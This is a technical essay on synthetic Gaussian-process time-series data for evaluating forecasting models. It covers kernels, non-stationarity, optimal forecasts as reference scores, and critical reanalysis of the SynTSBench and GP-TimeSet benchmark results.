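| 720 | 14.3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8,760 | 173 | 1 | 1.00 |

The random walk and the stationary process start at the same point and spread out at a similar rate on the first day. After a year, the random walk is typically 13 units from its start, while the stationary process is still within a unit or two of its mean.

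Scaling the data doesn't remove this difference. If an experimenter trains on the first 70% of a random walk and tests on the last 10%, the split used for GP-TimeSet, the expected squared distance of the test values from the training mean is about four times the expected variance of the training values, however long the series is. The mean forecast would therefore score roughly 4 instead of 1.

Taking differences between neighbouring values makes a random walk stationary, and subtracting the trend line does the same for a series with a linear trend in its mean. The two methods aren't interchangeable. *A critique of the application of unit root tests* (Cochrane, 1991) cites earlier work showing that removing a fitted trend from a random walk creates spurious patterns.

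### Breaks

Lloyd and colleagues found changepoints essential for realistic models of time series. Their changepoint kernel fades one kernel out and another in:

$$k(t,t') = w(t)\,k_1(t,t')\,w(t') + (1-w(t))\,k_2(t,t')\,(1-w(t')),$$

$$w(t) = \tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{c-t}{s}\right).$$

The weight w falls from 1 to 0 around time c, and s sets how gradually. With s = 5 hours, the weight drops from 0.98 to 0.02 over 20 hours. If the two kernels have different variances, the variance of the series changes. If they have different length scales, the series becomes smoother or rougher, and if they have different periods, its cycle changes. Two constant kernels produce a level shift, with one random level before the break and an independent one after it.

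A series with a break is non-stationary even if the same kernel is used on both sides, because values well before the break are independent of values well after it. If the variance is 1 and the switch is abrupt, the series typically jumps by 1.4 standard deviations at the break.

As a side effect, a gradual switch lowers the variance around each break. At time c both weights are ½, so two kernels of variance 1 give a total variance of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The series therefore tends to shrink towards its mean around every break, starting before c. A network could learn to use this as a warning signal that real breaks may not provide. To prevent this, the experimenter can divide k(t, t′) by the standard deviations at t and t′, a normalisation that Rasmussen and Williams give for kernels in general.

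Multiplying two such weights confines a pattern to a stretch of time. In 400 years of solar data, Lloyd and colleagues' system found a 10.8-year cycle that stopped in 1643 and resumed in 1716. This gap closely matches the Maunder minimum, a period with very few sunspots.

### Changes in smoothness

An experimenter may want to change only the smoothness. Replacing ℓ with a function ℓ(t) in the squared exponential formula doesn't generally give a valid kernel, but the Gibbs kernel does:

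$$k(t,t') = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(t)\,\ell(t')}{\ell(t)^2+\ell(t')^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\ell(t)^2+\ell(t')^2}\right).$$

If ℓ(t) is constant, this is the ordinary squared exponential. The variance is always 1, since both factors equal 1 when t = t′.

The square root can cause an unintended break in the series. If the length scale drops abruptly from 96 to 12 hours, the square root is 0.50 for any two times on opposite sides of the drop, so even neighbouring values there have a correlation of at most 0.50. The series typically jumps by one standard deviation, although the experimenter only meant to make it rougher. Changing ℓ(t) gradually avoids the jump.

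Warping time avoids it even when the change is abrupt. The experimenter replaces ordinary time with a clock u(t) that runs at a varying speed and applies a stationary kernel to the clock times. Tolpin (2019), in *Warped Input Gaussian Processes for Time Series Forecasting*, builds the clock step by step:

$$u_i = u_{i-1} + \lambda_i\,(t_i - t_{i-1}).$$

Where λ is above 1, warped time passes faster than ordinary time, so the series is more volatile. For a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 24 hours, λ = 4 raises the typical hourly change from 0.04 to 0.17. A daily cycle has to stay on ordinary time, since otherwise it would repeat every six hours wherever λ is 4. Tolpin therefore warps time only for the other components.

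Tolpin generated 100 series whose clock speeds varied randomly but smoothly, and compared an ordinary GP with one that estimates the clock. On series with a cycle, estimating the clock improved the average negative log predictive density (lower is better) from −0.26 to −0.33. On series without a cycle, it improved the average from 0.27 to 0.24, but the reported error ranges overlap.

A process with a random clock is non-stationary for any given clock. Averaged over all clocks, it is stationary if the probabilities of fast and slow spells stay the same over time. For a testbed, this distinction matters less in practice than whether the training data contain enough spells of each kind to learn from.

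### Why a statistical test can get it wrong

Real data come without a kernel, so researchers often rely on the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the simple version, a regression of each change on the previous value:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \gamma\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

γ is zero for a random walk and negative for a series that returns to its mean. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. If the regression includes an intercept and the series is long, the test rejects the random walk at the usual 5% level when the statistic is below about −2.9. The augmented version adds the last p changes as inputs to the regression.

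The test's default is a random walk, so a series with too little evidence either way is labeled "non-stationary". For the stationary process in the table above, γ is −0.01. With 200 hourly values, the standard error is also about 0.01, so the true value is only one standard error below zero. The test would need roughly 1,500 values to reject the random walk more often than not.

Short stretches of smooth series are especially hard to test. A squared exponential series with a length scale of 96 hours is close to a straight line over 96 hours, so a window of that length usually shows no return to the mean. Smooth series also require more past changes in the regression, because each change resembles the one before. Paparoditis and Politis (2013) explain in *The Asymptotic Size and Power of the Augmented Dickey-Fuller Test* that adding past changes weakens the test because a long run of them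 nearly determines the current level of a stationary series, so the regression can't separate the effect of the level from that of the changes. Their theorem implies that in very large samples the statistic for a stationary series is about −√(n/p), where n is the number of observations and p is the number of past changes, so using four times as many past changes would halve the statistic.

*Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021) applied nine such tests to 75,000 generated series and found that they often mistook stationary series with slow mean reversion for random walks. Cochrane shows that no test can always tell stationary from non-stationary series. For example, adding a random walk with steps of 0.001 to a stationary series of variance 1 makes the sum formally non-stationary, but after a year of hourly data the random walk has contributed a variance of less than 0.01.

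Forecasting papers use the ADF statistic to measure how non-stationary a dataset is. *DBCM* (2026) lists −1.90 for Exchange, the least stationary of its datasets by this measure, and −26.68 for Weather. Part of the gap is due to length, because the statistic of a stationary series grows in magnitude with √n and Weather has seven times as many time steps. At Exchange's length, Weather's value would be about −10, all else equal. The test also detects only one kind of non-stationarity. A series from a Gibbs kernel could get a strongly negative score even though its smoothness changes over time.

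### What a forecaster has to do

A trend in the mean requires extrapolation. On a noiseless line, the forecast h steps ahead is the last value plus h times the last change. This is a weighted sum of the last two values, so a linear model can represent it at any level. Extrapolation is harder for a nonlinear network because the test values lie outside its training range. With the 70/10 split above, a rising line is about 3 training standard deviations above the training mean in the test period, compared with at most 1.7 during training. Instance normalisation brings the values back into range, but the network still has to continue the slope.

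On a random walk, the model has to track the latest level rather than continue the slope, because the next step is independent of all earlier ones. NLinear suits this because it subtracts the last value. Instance normalisation subtracts the window's mean, so the network still has to learn how far the last value is from that mean.

A model cannot predict an abrupt break at a random time from past values alone. It has to detect the change afterward and disregard older values. If the level shifted 20 steps ago, 76 of the 96 values in a typical window come from the old level, so the window's mean mostly reflects that level. A single long series with one break provides at most one example to learn from, so a testbed needs many series with breaks at different times.

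Modelling the break explicitly may not be necessary, though the evidence here comes from one dataset. Lloyd and colleagues compared several methods on call-centre data with a large discontinuity, training on the first 90% and forecasting the rest. Compared with the best method, the error was 23 times as large for a single squared exponential kernel, 3.5 times for a model with changepoints, and only 1.8 times for a sum of squared exponentials without changepoints, perhaps because a component with a short length scale fitted the jump.

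When the smoothness varies, the model has to estimate from the window how long recent movements will last, because a slope can persist for days in a calm period but may disappear within hours in a volatile one.

On a slowly varying stationary series, the forecast should move back towards the average as the horizon grows. GP-TimeSet can test whether a model has learned this, but not whether it can follow a continuing trend.

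## The best possible forecast as a yardstick

The kernel of a stationary series determines how quickly the forecast should return to the average. Anyone who knows the kernel can compute the best possible forecast and its expected error. A testbed can therefore show how far each model is from the lowest achievable score.

### The optimal forecast for a known kernel

Let x be the values in the lookback window and Y a future value. For any forecast a, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

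$$E[(Y-a)^2 \mid x] = \text{Var}(Y \mid x) + (a - E[Y \mid x])^2.$$

The first part doesn't depend on a. The second is zero if a is the conditional mean, the average of Y over all futures compatible with the window. The conditional mean is therefore the optimal forecast. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) calls the remaining error the Bayes error and attributes it to randomness in the data itself.

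For a GP with mean zero, both parts have a formula. Let K_pp be the matrix of kernel values between the times in the window (the past), K_ff the same for the future times, and K_fp the kernel values between future and past, with K_pf as its transpose. The course notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* take the result from Rasmussen and Williams:

$$Y \mid x \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(K_{fp}K_{pp}^{-1}x,\;\; K_{ff} - K_{fp}K_{pp}^{-1}K_{pf}\right).$$

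If the observations contain independent noise, its variance goes on the diagonals of K_pp and K_ff.

The three-point series from the kernel exp(−r²/2) had the values 1.2, 0.33 and 0.05. To forecast the third value from the first two, the formula gives weights of −0.368 and 0.830, so the forecast is

−0.368 × 1.2 + 0.830 × 0.33 = −0.17.

The negative weight on the older value makes the forecast continue the decline. The conditional variance is 0.739² = 0.55. The actual error is 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22, which is the third random number, 0.3, times its weight of 0.739. The optimal forecast includes everything except this term, because the third random number hadn't been drawn yet.

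An optimal forecast can look wrong in a plot. If a series is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, the best forecast is a flat line, even though the series won't stay flat. *Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting for Alleviating Over-smoothing in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) proves more generally that if some average of two possible futures is not a possible future, there is a process whose optimal forecast could never happen.

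### On one kernel, the best forecaster is linear

The matrix K_fp K_pp⁻¹ depends on the kernel and the times but not on the values in the window, so each forecast is a fixed weighted sum of past values, which is what a linear forecaster computes. On data from one fixed kernel, no nonlinear network can therefore beat the best linear map in expectation.

A trained linear model can still forecast worse than a neural network, because training has to estimate its weights, often tens of thousands of them, from finite data. If the linear model overfits, a network that learns a smoother or simpler rule may come closer to the optimum.

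The result also assumes that the test series are new draws. Suppose an experimenter draws a single series from a periodic kernel with a 24-step period, cuts the training and test data from it, and uses a 12-step window. A network could memorise the waveform during training, use the window to find the current position in it, and predict the values that follow. This nonlinear rule can beat the linear formula because it uses information from outside the window. The advantage would disappear on a new draw with a different waveform.

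### A case where a score near 1 is close to optimal

Take the exponential kernel (the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2) with variance 1 and a length scale of 24 steps:

$$k(r) = \exp(-r/24).$$

Each value is 0.959 times the previous one plus new noise, so values before the last one add no information. The optimal forecast h steps ahead is the last value times exp(−h/24). If the last value is 2, the forecast is 0.74 after 24 steps and 0.04 after 96. The expected squared error at step h is

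$$1 - \exp(-h/12),$$

which is 0.08 at one step, 0.86 at 24 steps and 0.98 at 48 steps. Repeating the last value has an error of 2(1 − exp(−h/24)), which exceeds 1 from the 17th step on.

The table shows the expected MSE averaged over all steps up to the horizon. The last column gives the lowest error that a model with instance normalisation can reach from a window of 96 steps.

| Horizon | Optimal | Mean forecast | Repeat last value | Best with instance normalisation |
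|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 96 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| 336 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| 720 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.93 | 1.30 |

A model that scores 0.90 over 96 steps has achieved 83% of the largest possible improvement over the mean forecast (0.10 out of 0.12), even though its score looks barely better than the mean forecast's 1.00. Over 720 steps the largest possible improvement is only 0.016, so even a perfect model would score 0.984, which would look like a failure to someone who expects scores like DLinear's 0.14 on Electricity.

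The last column follows from the same formula. Because instance normalisation removes the window's level and restores it at the end, the forecast is the last value plus some function of the differences within the window. For Gaussian data, the best such forecast is again linear, with weights on the window's values that sum to 1. The model effectively has to estimate the long-run level from each window, although the level is always zero. With a window of 96 steps and a length scale of 24, this estimate is poor. A model with instance normalisation and this window therefore cannot beat the mean forecast on this series over 96 steps or more, unless it receives the level in some other way. A window of 336 steps lowers the best score over 96 steps from 1.09 to 0.96. On a random walk, the restriction would not increase the error, since the optimal forecast is the last value.

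These numbers are averages over many draws, and scores on a single test set can be far from them. If the test data are the last 876 hours of a year, the average squared value of this series has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the mean forecast could easily score 0.8 or 1.2. It is safer to run the optimal forecast on the same test windows as the models and compare their scores.

### When the kernel has to be inferred

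For GP data, nonlinearity can pay only if the kernel varies between series and the model has to infer it from the window. Suppose each series has kernel r with probability π_r. Write W_r for the matrix of optimal weights under kernel r, and K_r for the covariance matrix of the window. The optimal forecast is then

$$E[Y \mid x] = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, W_r x, \qquad P(r \mid x) = \frac{\pi_r\, \mathcal{N}(x; 0, K_r)}{\sum_s \pi_s\, \mathcal{N}(x; 0, K_s)}.$$

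Each W_r x is linear, but the probabilities depend on the window in a nonlinear way.

In a small example, a forecaster gets a window of two values from one of two equally likely processes, both with variance 1. In one process, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, and the best forecast of the next value is 0.9 times the last one. The other is white noise, for which the best forecast is 0.

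| Window | Probability of the correlated process | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 2, 2 | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| −1, 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00 |

If both values in the window double, a linear map has to double its forecast, from 0.71 to 1.42. The optimal forecast rises further, to 1.69, because two large, similar values are stronger evidence of correlation. A jump from −1 to 1 practically rules out correlation, so the optimal forecast drops to zero even though the last value is the same as in the first row.

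Classical software usually picks one model for a series and forecasts as if that model were certainly right. AutoARIMA, for example, does this with an autoregressive model. In the first row, this approach would give 0.90 instead of 0.71. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes such "plug-in" procedures as suboptimal approximations to the rule that averages over the possible models. A network trained on many series from the same mixture approximates the averaging rule directly.

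Lan, Mei and colleagues built a dataset of this kind for *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* (2026). Half of its series come from a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 28 steps, and half from a periodic kernel with a period of 24 steps and a length scale of 0.55. All have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Lan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 512 series to forecast four steps from the previous 64, without information about which kernel produced each series. They compared four ways of encoding the input positions. Their own method, BTA, which adapts the encoding to each window, had the lowest MSE over both kinds of series, at 0.179. RoPE was next, at 0.212.

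Lan and colleagues' table doesn't include the optimum or a simple baseline, but both can be calculated from the two kernels and the noise variance. In the next table, the first two rows are their results and the others are these calculations.

| Forecast | Smooth series | Periodic series |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with RoPE | 0.135 | 0.289 |
| Transformer with BTA | 0.099 | 0.258 |
| Repeat the last value | 0.03 | 0.97 |
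| Repeat the last cycle | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Last value plus the change one cycle earlier | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Optimum if the kernel is known | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |

On the smooth series, repeating the last value has less than a third of BTA's error. On the periodic series, repeating the last cycle has less than a tenth of BTA's error. The fifth row shows a single linear rule that works on both kinds of series without identifying the kernel. To forecast three steps ahead, it takes the last value and adds the change over the three steps that began 24 steps earlier. Its average error is about 0.05, so nonlinearity can lower the error by less than 0.04 on this dataset.

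The comparison may still rank the four encodings correctly for this small transformer, but it doesn't show that any of them lets a model forecast these series well. A likely reason for the high errors is that the transformer averages its 64 outputs before the final layer, which makes it hard to give enough weight to the last value or the last cycle.

### SynTSBench and its reference scores

SynTSBench, which Tan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports an optimum next to most of its results. Its series, most of which are not GP draws, include 11 trend functions, 10 periodic signals, random processes such as random walks and ARMA (autoregressive models that also use past noise terms), groups of linked variables, and simulations of data such as retail sales and network traffic. The experimenter can add noise or anomalies.

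Tan and colleagues trained 15 models:

- the transformers Autoformer, PatchTST, iTransformer, CATS and TimeLLM
- the linear model DLinear
- the MLP-based models TimeMixer, TSMixer, N-BEATS and N-HiTS
- PaiFilter and TexFilter, which filter the input's frequencies
- the convolutional network TimesNet
- the recurrent network SegRNN
- TimeKAN, which learns its activation functions

Tan and colleagues also tested three pretrained forecasters. Most series had 5,000 steps, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Horizons ranged from 10 to 192 steps. The trained models always had a window of 96 steps, which the team acknowledges limits what the results show about other window lengths.

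The optimal forecast is found by splitting each series into a predictable and an unpredictable part, then adding the expected value of the unpredictable part to the predictable one. Trends and cycles without noise are fully predictable, so their optimal forecast has zero error. For white noise the optimal forecast is the mean, for a random walk it is the last value, and for an ARMA process it is the forecast of the model with the true parameters.

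### Error against the observations and against the clean signal

For the noise experiment, Tan and colleagues used two trends, a sine wave, and sums of two and five sine waves. They added Gaussian noise at several strengths, which they give as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{variance of the signal}}{\text{variance of the noise}}.$$

At 20 dB the noise has a hundredth of the signal's variance, at 0 dB the same variance, and at −10 dB ten times as much. Tan and colleagues then compared each 96-step forecast with both the noisy observations and the clean signal. The table shows the errors of six models.

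| Model | −10 dB, observations | −10 dB, clean signal | 0 dB, clean signal | 10 dB, clean signal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 1.033 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
| PaiFilter | 1.038 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
| DLinear | 1.063 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Autoformer | 1.070 | 0.065 | 0.260 | 0.215 | 0.185 |
| PatchTST | 1.086 | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
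| N-HiTS | 2.199 | 1.222 | 0.882 | 0.197 | <0.001 |
| Optimum | 1.0045 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At −10 dB, every model except N-HiTS has an error between 1.03 and 1.09 against the observations, a range of about 5%. Against the clean signal, PatchTST's error is more than three times TimesNet's. Tan and colleagues conclude that error against the observations can't distinguish models under strong noise.

The two measures are closely related, however. Future noise is independent of the forecast, so on average

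$$\text{error against observations} = \text{error against clean signal} + \text{noise variance}.$$

The noise variance, 1.0045, is the same for every model and equals the error of the best possible forecast. Subtracting it from PatchTST's error of 1.086 against the observations gives 0.082, which matches the model's error against the clean signal. For 12 of the 15 models, this subtraction comes within 0.005 of the error against the clean signal. The error against the observations therefore contains most of the same information, but a reader needs to know the best possible error to extract it.

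The clean signal still gives a more precise comparison, because in a finite test set the noise happens to correlate slightly with each model's errors. This makes CATS, for example, look better than it is. Its error is 0.039 above the optimum, but 0.053 when measured against the clean signal. On real data, there is no clean signal to compare with and the optimum is unknown.

At −10 dB, the clean part of a scaled sine wave has a variance of 1/11, so a model that ignored the cycle and predicted the mean would have an error of about 0.09. PatchTST's average error of 0.082 is close to that, although the average includes two trends, on which predicting the mean would do worse. N-HiTS does far worse than predicting the mean. Its forecasts vary about as much as the noisy observations, which fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that it overfits to noise.

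Errors at different noise levels aren't directly comparable because the variance of the scaled signal changes with the noise. After scaling, a sine wave has a variance of 0.09 at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB and 0.5 at 0 dB, so there is much more signal to predict at 0 dB. Autoformer's error against the clean signal rises from 0.065 to 0.260 between these two levels, but this doesn't mean that noise helps it.

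The printed optimum of 1.0045 is partly due to chance. For the three periodic signals, noise makes up 10/11 of the variance, so the expected optimum is 0.91. For the two trends, the expected optimum is at most 1 if the scaling uses the training data, as is usual. The average over all five signals should therefore be no higher than 0.95. The printed value is higher probably because the noise was a little stronger in the test data than in the training data. Comparing the models with the theoretical 0.95 would have made all of them look worse than they are.

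The optimum of zero against the clean signal is too strict for a different reason. It assumes the signal is fully known, but a model has to estimate the current phase from 96 very noisy values. For a single sine wave of known frequency at −10 dB, the best linear map has an error of about 0.016 against the clean signal. If the amplitude is also known, a nonlinear rule could reach about 0.01. Nonlinearity can help here even with just one process because a sine wave with fixed amplitude and random phase isn't Gaussian. TimesNet's 0.025 is therefore closer to the achievable limit than a comparison with zero suggests.

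The same reasoning explains much of DLinear's error of 0.054. Fitting 96 weights for each future step to about 3,300 noisy training windows adds roughly 0.03 to the unavoidable 0.016, for a total of about 0.046 on a single sine wave. This suggests that most of DLinear's error comes from the short training series and the noisy window, and little from the model being linear.

Tan and colleagues also write that transformers degrade most as noise increases, but their results don't clearly support this. At −10 dB, iTransformer has an error of 0.043 against the clean signal, which is lower than DLinear's, and the model that degrades most is N-HiTS, an MLP. They report no error bars, on the grounds that their experiments use deterministic patterns with known optimal solutions. But the noise and the networks' starting weights are random, so the gap between TimesNet (0.025) and PaiFilter (0.030) could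 change with another draw.

### Four scores that every study should print

A reader can interpret a model's score on generated data only next to a few reference scores from the same test windows:

- **The optimum** shows how much of the error is avoidable. If computing it from the window is impractical, the error of someone who knows the whole signal is still a valid lower limit.
- **The mean forecast** shows whether the model learned anything. It should use the training mean, so that it also reveals a change of level between training and testing.
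- **The last value** is optimal for a random walk and hard to beat on smooth series over a few steps. On white noise it scores 2.
- **The last cycle** shows whether a model does more than copy. With noise of variance s² on a fixed cycle, copying the last cycle scores 2s². Averaging the four cycles in a window of 96 hourly values scores 1.25s².

SynTSBench reports the mean forecast and the last-value forecast only for its random processes, at a horizon of 10 steps, and never reports the last-cycle forecast. Its noise table would be easier to read with all three alongside the best possible forecast.

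With the optimum and the mean forecast, a study can also report the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved:

$$\frac{\text{MSE of mean forecast} - \text{MSE of model}}{\text{MSE of mean forecast} - \text{optimal MSE}}.$$

This share is 1 for an optimal model, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for one that does worse. It becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. For the exponential kernel over 720 steps, a difference of 0.008 between two models would change the share by half, and chance alone could produce a difference that large.

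## Sixteen models compared on Gaussian process data

Hankemeier and Schilling built GP-TimeSet to find out which parts of a forecasting model suit which kinds of data. They trained sixteen models on series from five kernels and drew conclusions about decomposition, Fourier transforms and transformers. They did not report any of the four reference scores, so readers have to infer from the tables how good the forecasts are.

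### The experiment

GP-TimeSet has one dataset per kernel: squared exponential, periodic, rational quadratic (α = 1), locally periodic (the product of the first two) and combined (their sum). Each dataset covers one year of hourly values (8,760 steps) in four separately drawn channels. All kernels have a length scale of 0.5, and the cycles have a period of 24. Only 10⁻¹⁰ is added to the diagonal, so the series should contain practically no noise.

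Every model receives 96 steps and forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. The first 70% of each series is for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 10%, or 876 steps, for testing.

One of the sixteen models is Hankemeier and Schilling's own, TimeFlex. It works as follows:

1. Normalise the window with RevIN (optional).
2. Decompose the window into a "trend" and a "seasonal" remainder.
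3. Forecast the trend with a single linear layer.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the remainder, which gives the strength and phase of each frequency in the window.
5. Pass these through convolutions whose filter points lie further and further apart, and transform the result back.
6. Add the two forecasts, with a learned weight for each.

### The scores and the authors' conclusions

The table shows the MSE of eleven of the models at a horizon of 96 steps.

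| Model | Periodic | Squared exp. | Locally periodic | Rational quadratic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleNet | 0.452 | 0.473 | 1.020 | 1.021 | 0.849 |
| TimeFlex | 0.461 | 0.478 | 1.069 | 1.034 | 0.878 |
| WaveMask | 0.494 | 0.486 | 1.043 | 1.057 | 0.862 |
| DLinear | 0.496 | 0.488 | 1.047 | 1.064 | 0.861 |
| NLinear | 0.499 | 0.524 | 1.129 | 1.316 | 1.447 |
| RLinear | 0.493 | 0.612 | 1.137 | 1.216 | 1.463 |
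| PatchTST | 0.475 | 0.609 | 1.189 | 1.267 | 1.403 |
| Crossformer | 0.679 | 0.517 | 1.061 | 1.279 | 1.000 |
| iTransformer | 0.615 | 0.833 | 1.189 | 1.366 | 1.840 |
| WaveNet | 0.717 | 1.063 | 1.455 | 2.083 | 1.511 |
| FEDformer | 0.525 | 2.015 | 1.497 | 1.446 | 2.694 |

The next table gives the lowest MSE that any of the sixteen reached at each horizon.

| Kernel | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
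|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.452 (CycleNet) | 0.472 (CycleNet) | 0.463 (CycleNet) | 0.460 (CycleNet) |
| Squared exp. | 0.473 (CycleNet) | 0.560 (NLinear) | 0.764 (WaveMask) | 0.863 (DLinear) |
| Locally periodic | 1.020 (CycleNet) | 0.942 (CycleNet) | 0.946 (CycleNet) | 0.985 (TimeFlex) |
| Rational quadratic | 1.021 (CycleNet) | 0.938 (Crossformer) | 1.070 (WaveMask) | 0.975 (CycleNet) |
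| Combined | 0.849 (CycleNet) | 1.261 (TimeFlex) | 1.055 (DLinear) | 0.911 (WaveMask) |

CycleNet won 11 of the 20 settings. It receives the cycle length in advance, learns one average cycle from the training data, and forecasts the remainder with a linear layer or a small MLP. WaveMask, which won three, is DLinear trained on extra series made by altering the training data.

Hankemeier and Schilling conclude that processing trend and seasonality separately gives significantly better results on the data they call non-stationary, although all five kernels are stationary. They also conclude that Fourier and wavelet transforms substantially improve forecasts of complex periodic patterns. Transformers did not perform best. Hankemeier and Schilling attribute this to possible overfitting on small datasets and suggest testing transformers on larger ones. With more data, a transformer could match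 the linear models here but not beat them, because the optimal forecast for a single known kernel is linear.

### Scores that look like the mean forecast

On the locally periodic and rational quadratic data, the lowest errors lie between 0.94 and 1.07. Always predicting the training average has an expected error of about 1, but its actual error on these 876 test steps could be some way above or below that. It is therefore unclear whether any model did better than this mean forecast on these two of the five datasets. A row in each table giving the mean forecast's error would have answered the question.

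The weaker models on the locally periodic data are also probably forecasting something close to the average of the input window, rather than overfitting. SparseTSF, PatchTST, VCFormer, Autoformer and iTransformer have very different architectures, yet they all score between 1.182 and 1.191 at 96 steps and between 1.006 and 1.012 at 336 steps. Five overfitted networks would be unlikely to have such similar errors. A model with instance normalisation forecasts the window's average whenever its network outputs zero, and Autoformer starts its trend forecast from that average.

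The periodic data raise a different problem, because the best score is 0.45 when copying the last cycle would give an error of practically zero. The cycle is 24 steps long and has no noise, so it repeats exactly, and the window contains four copies of it. DLinear, NLinear and RLinear can all represent the copying rule with a single weight of 1.

The time unit doesn't explain this. Hankemeier and Schilling don't state whether the kernel's inputs are in hours or days, and neither unit fits all the scores:

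- **Hours.** A squared exponential series with a length scale of 0.5 hours is almost white noise. Over 876 steps and four channels, the mean forecast would nearly always score between 0.95 and 1.05, and no model could do much better. CycleNet scored 0.47.
- **Days.** The length scale would then be 12 steps, which is at least possible. But a period of 24 days would last 576 steps, six times the window. Forecasts of the periodic series over 96 steps should then be much easier than over 336, and CycleNet's errors are 0.452 and 0.463.

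The scores on the periodic data could come from a daily cycle with strong noise. If noise makes up 45% of the variance, a model that has learned the cycle from many repetitions, as CycleNet does, would score about 0.45 at every horizon. A linear model has to estimate the cycle from the window instead. With this kernel, nearly all of a cycle's variance is in its first four harmonics, so the model estimates about nine numbers from 96 noisy values. This adds roughly 9/96 of the noise variance to the error, for a total of 0.49. DLinear, NLinear and RLinear score between 0.493 and 0.499.

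This is only an inference from the scores. A noise term of 10⁻¹⁰ is far too small to produce them, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Comparison with a forecaster that uses the true process would have revealed the discrepancy immediately. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study with nine known processes, includes such forecasters for several of them. For example, it lists ARIMA as the correctly specified model for an autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.7. For GP-TimeSet, the equivalent is the GP formula with the true kernel.

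### DLinear is still a linear map

The evidence that decomposition helps comes from two comparisons. DLinear, which decomposes the window, beats NLinear and RLinear, which don't, and TimeFlex beats WaveNet. At 96 steps, the linear models differ most on the combined data, where DLinear scores 0.86 and the other two score 1.45 and 1.46.

Decomposition can't be what lets DLinear make better forecasts, because it doesn't add any forecasts that a plain linear model lacks. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved this in a few lines. A moving average is itself a weighted sum, so the trend of a window x is Dx for some fixed matrix D, and the remainder is x − Dx. If DLinear applies weights B to the remainder and C to the trend, its forecast is

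$$B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx = (B - BD + CD)\,x,$$

plus a constant. That is one matrix times the window. Conversely, DLinear can reproduce any linear model with weights A by setting both B and C to A.

For a window of 2, 4 and 9, a three-step moving average that repeats the end values gives a last trend value of (4 + 9 + 9)/3 = 7.33, leaving a remainder of 1.67. A rule that adds half the remainder to the trend forecasts 8.17. A plain linear model with weights of 0, 1/6 and 5/6 on the three values gives the same result.

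Normalisation, by contrast, does restrict a linear model. Toner and Darlow showed that the weights NLinear uses for each forecast must sum to 1, although NLinear can still add a constant. RLinear's weights have the same restriction, and its constant is multiplied by the window's standard deviation. DLinear can therefore represent every forecast that NLinear can, as well as some that NLinear can't.

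DLinear's two sets of weights could still affect training, especially if it stops early, but the effect seems small. Minimising the squared error of a linear model is a convex problem, so with enough data there is one best solution, and a formula gives it directly. Toner and Darlow trained several variants for 50 epochs on ETTh1 and found nearly identical weights. The formula's solution beat the trained models in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon.

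They also tested linear models with and without each component. Their results for ETTh2 at a horizon of 720 show the two effects separately:

| | Without decomposition | With decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 0.619 ± 0.019 | 0.664 ± 0.040 |
| With normalisation | 0.384 ± 0.001 | 0.384 ± 0.0001 |

On this dataset, normalisation reduces the error by about 0.25, presumably because the level drifts. Decomposition makes no difference beyond the variation between training runs. Hankemeier and Schilling report only two of this table's kinds of linear model on GP-TimeSet, one with decomposition alone and one with normalisation alone, so they can't tell which made the difference.

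The comparison between TimeFlex and WaveNet also doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because the models differ in TimeFlex's Fourier transform and in the linear layer that carries the trend straight to the output. TimeFlex leads by 0.21 to 0.26 even on the periodic data, which have no trend to separate. Autoformer and FEDformer also use decomposition, but they score 2.13 and 2.69 on the combined data at 96 steps, among the worst results there.

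The framework that Zhao and colleagues built for real data can switch decomposition and instance normalisation on or off separately, which is the control missing here. Combining these with other components gives more than 100 architectures. Varying the same two components on GP data would answer the question directly.

### What normalisation costs on mean-reverting data

A forecast whose weights sum to 1 always follows the window's level, which is the wrong response on a stationary series at long horizons. Suppose the series has mean 0 and variance 1, the window is nearly flat at 1.5, and the horizon is so long that the current level no longer helps predict the future value. NLinear and RLinear both forecast about 1.5, while DLinear can forecast 0. The expected squared error is then about 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 for the two normalised models and 1 for DLinear.

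The cost should therefore depend on how much the average of a 96-step window varies. Averaging Hankemeier and Schilling's scores over the four horizons gives the following:

| Kernel | DLinear | NLinear | RLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared exp. | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Locally periodic | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Rational quadratic | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| Combined | 1.03 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

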